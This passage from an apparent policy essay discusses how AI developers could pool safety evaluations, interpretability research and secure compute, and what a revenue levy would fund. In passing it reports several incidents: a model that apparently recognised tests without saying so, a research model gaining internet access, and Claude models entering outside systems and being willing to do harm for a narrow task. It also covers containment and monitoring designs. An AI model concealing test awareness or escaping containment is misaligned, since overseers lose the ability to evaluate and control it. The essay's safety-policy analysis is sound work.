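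Brundage and colleagues also consider having insurers pay, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. They do not recommend any one arrangement, since there is little evidence on which works best. Several of them work for organisations that do evaluations, so they are not entirely neutral about whether auditing should grow, but this makes their frankness about the problems with payment more convincing.

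### Interpretability methods can travel, but the tools cannot

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, a new interpretability tool, show how much of this kind of work developers could share. While a language model processes text, its internal state consists of long lists of numbers, which mean nothing to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turn them into sentences like this:

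1. One copy of the model learns to describe a list of numbers in words.
2. Another copy learns to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction comes close to the original, so the description has to contain real information.

Anthropic's researchers used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release. They found cases where the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested but did not say so. An evaluator reading only the model's answers could have missed this.

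Anthropic published the training code, so any developer can now apply the method to its own model. It also published finished tools for popular open models, whose weights anyone can download. But both halves of the tool for Claude started as copies of Claude, so Anthropic couldn't give Google that tool without also giving it two altered copies of Claude.

Much of Anthropic's current interpretability work has the same limitation. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes the team's shift from trying to fully explain how neural networks work towards research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The team now wants to catch misbehaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning, and to find out why a model did something wrong. This work has become more urgent because recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, do more of their reasoning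 without writing it down.

A monitor for Claude has to read Claude's internal state, and an investigation into one of Claude's failures may reveal how Anthropic trained it. Rivals can share what they learn about building monitors, but each would have to build and run its own. They could more easily share another of the team's priorities, basic research on how models think and how they apply their training to new situations.

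A pool could start with that kind of research on open models, so no member has to expose anything. Felstead also suggests developers could jointly build models for safety testing. Researchers from rival companies could then examine such a model's internals together without seeing one another's products.

The best fit for interpretability tools is a grant fund that publishes everything, as the drug companies did with their genetic map. Each developer would then pay to adapt the methods to its own models. Twenty researchers at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $10 million a year, and another $5 million might pay for computing. Developers that didn't contribute would benefit too, but at this scale that shouldn't matter much. These figures are assumptions, and tools for the largest models could cost far more to train.

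Such a fund could also support research that the companies have been leaving behind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a shift similar to Anthropic's a year earlier, so two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. A pool is the obvious remedy if they did so because no single company wants to pay for slow research that helps everyone, but if the research was not working, a pool might just spend more money on it.

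Lindsey's account supports both explanations, since it mentions urgent safety needs and the difficulty of a complete explanation. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers had long worried that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, because one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames much of this on the design of early networks and on weak tools. With ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in an image model's last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and understanding single neurons is still far from explaining why an agent covered up a mistake. But a fund could pay several outside groups to test the idea for much less than it costs to train a frontier model.

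Some interpretability research may not be precompetitive. Lindsey, for example, wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour. A developer that could do this might build an assistant that follows instructions more reliably, which customers would pay for. Anthropic published its code, which suggests that it did not expect to lose many customers by sharing the method. That is only weak evidence, because outsiders cannot see what companies choose not to publish. A pool would find out more by asking each developer to contribute a method it has not published yet. If they all refuse, the work is probably less precompetitive than they claim.

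### Secure compute puts the most at stake

A secure facility has to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. It must also keep a model under test from reaching the outside world, especially when the testers have switched off its safeguards to see what it can do.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November it described its new precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

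Developers could share much of the infrastructure for secure compute while keeping separate facilities. They could jointly pay for containment software, a common design for the halt system, and a team of security experts to attack each member's facilities and report what they find to that member. The developers couldn't publish the details, because they would help attackers. This work suits a membership consortium with its own permanent staff. Its fees should be low for small companies, because a model stolen from one developer can harm everyone.

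Sharing the facility itself is much riskier. Suppose six developers each keep a model at their own site, and each site has a 2 percent chance of a theft in any year. Together they can expect 0.12 model thefts a year. Suppose they then put copies of all six models in a joint testing centre with a 1 percent annual chance of a break-in. They would still need the original copies to serve customers, so the centre's risk would add to the existing ones. If a break-in exposes every model there, expected thefts rise by half, to 0.18 a year, even though the centre is safer than any member's own site. The developers could also lose all six models at once, and a spy agency might try much harder to break into a place that holds them all.

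A mistake in a shared test environment could also affect several developers at once. In three of the incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems, the models reached the internet because a third party's evaluation environment was misconfigured, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If six developers relied on the same environment, one wrong setting could let six models reach the internet with their safeguards off. Anthropic also blamed the models' own behaviour, including their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, so better containment would not have solved the whole problem.

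One advantage of a shared environment is that engineers who find a mistake can fix it for every developer at once. Developers can get much of that benefit by running the same software at separate sites, although an undiscovered flaw would then affect all of them. They would be safer with at least two independent layers of protection, so that a flaw in the shared software could not by itself let a model escape.

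Evaluators could go to the models instead. They might work on locked-down computers in each developer's offices, or send their tests to a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. This would hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. In MELLODDY, ten drug companies used a similar approach to train a model together without moving their data. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models not in commercial use.

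One joint centre makes more sense for open models and for outside researchers who cannot afford their own computers, because a thief would gain little that isn't already public. If renting and running an AI chip costs $3 an hour, running 1,000 chips all year would cost about $26 million. A centre with 10,000 chips, enough for more demanding work, would cost about $263 million before paying for guards, networks or security staff. The $3 price is an assumption, and unusual security requirements could push it much higher. Either centre could charge developers by the hour and reserve free time for academics.

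### What a levy would buy

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), counted $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. A levy of 0.1 percent on that amount would raise $100 million a year. An independent board might spend it as follows:

| Item | Assumptions | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Test suites | 30 suites on 20 models, at $14,000 each | $8.4 million |
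| Automated audits | 10,000 on each of 20 models, at $30 each | $6 million |
| Evaluation staff | 100 people at $500,000 each | $50 million |
| Trials with people | 5 trials at $3 million each | $15 million |
| Interpretability methods | 20 researchers, plus computing | $15 million |
| Board, lawyers and checks on evaluators | The remainder | $5.6 million |
| Total | | $100 million |

The prices of the test suites and audits come from the two papers, and the other figures are guesses. The total would still be manageable even if some of the guesses were badly wrong. Doubling the computing costs for tests and audits would add $14.4 million, compared with $50 million for doubling staff costs, so the board should worry more about salaries than computing.

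Each year, this levy would raise ten times the original size of the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, but only a third of what American companies and securities dealers pay for the PCAOB. If OpenAI or Anthropic passed the whole cost on to its customers, a $20 subscription would go up by two cents.

A levy of 1 percent, the rate at which SEMATECH's members paid dues, would raise $1 billion, enough for everything in the table, a secure centre with 10,000 chips and more than $600 million of other work. The main constraint would then be the shortage of experts. At $500,000 each, $1 billion would pay for 2,000 people, but the field now employs a few hundred. The board would have to either hire from developers' own safety teams, which would mostly move experts between employers, or spend years training new ones. Starting at 0.1 percent and raising the rate as the workforce grows would waste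 less than starting at 1 percent.

Annualised revenue is a month's revenue multiplied by 12, so a fast-growing company will have earned less than that over the previous year. A real levy would use audited annual figures and might raise less at first. The calculation also leaves out Google, Meta and others. Including them would raise more, but accountants would have to decide, for example, how much of Google's advertising revenue comes from AI. Charging by the computing power each company uses to train and run its models might be simpler, although companies would have to let somebody measure it.

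A voluntary levy would have the same weakness as the Standards Authority, since any large member could leave and withdraw its funding. Members could agree to give two years' notice before leaving, as SEMATECH's members did, and the fund could keep a year's spending in reserve. These measures would give evaluators time to find other work or other funders, but only a law could make a developer keep paying evaluators it dislikes.

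### Could pooling leave less safety work than before?

Developers might use a pool as an excuse to spend less on safety themselves. SEMATECH's members probably cut their own research somewhat when they began paying dues. Whether a similar cut by AI developers would matter depends on which safety work they stop doing.

Suppose five developers each spend $40 million a year on safety tests that all of them need and $20 million on tests for their own products. If each instead paid $20 million into a pool for the common tests, their total spending would fall by a third, from $300 million to $200 million. The public could still be safer, because each model would undergo $100 million worth of common tests and $20 million worth of its own, twice as much as before.

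Sharing one evaluation suite would, however, lose some variety. If each of five separate suites had a one in five chance of missing a danger, and their misses were independent, all five would miss it only about once in 3,000 times. A company that found the danger could warn the others. A shared suite might be twice as good and miss the danger only one time in ten, but then every developer would miss it. Real suites overlap, so separate ones would protect the public less well than this calculation implies. The loss of variety is still a strong reason to keep several evaluators and for every developer to keep running some of its own tests.

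The developers could not easily write a contract that requires each of them to keep funding safety research outside the pool, because the NCRPA does not protect an agreement that requires members to do other research. They could each decide to publish what they spend on that research, so that journalists, customers and governments would notice a cut. A government could also set a minimum.

Members might also want tests that every model can pass. An independent board would make it harder for them to get such tests, as would letting any evaluator add tests and publish the results without asking members. But evaluators can be lazy or timid without anyone telling them to be, as the Gujarat auditors' false reports suggest.

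The board could run surprise checks on evaluators, like those in the experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, to see whether automated investigators could find the problem. A board could give evaluators a similar model without telling them what was wrong with it, then publish how many found the fault. Evaluators that kept missing such faults would lose their contracts. These checks would not reveal any developer's secrets, but an evaluator could get good at finding planted faults and still miss unintended ones.
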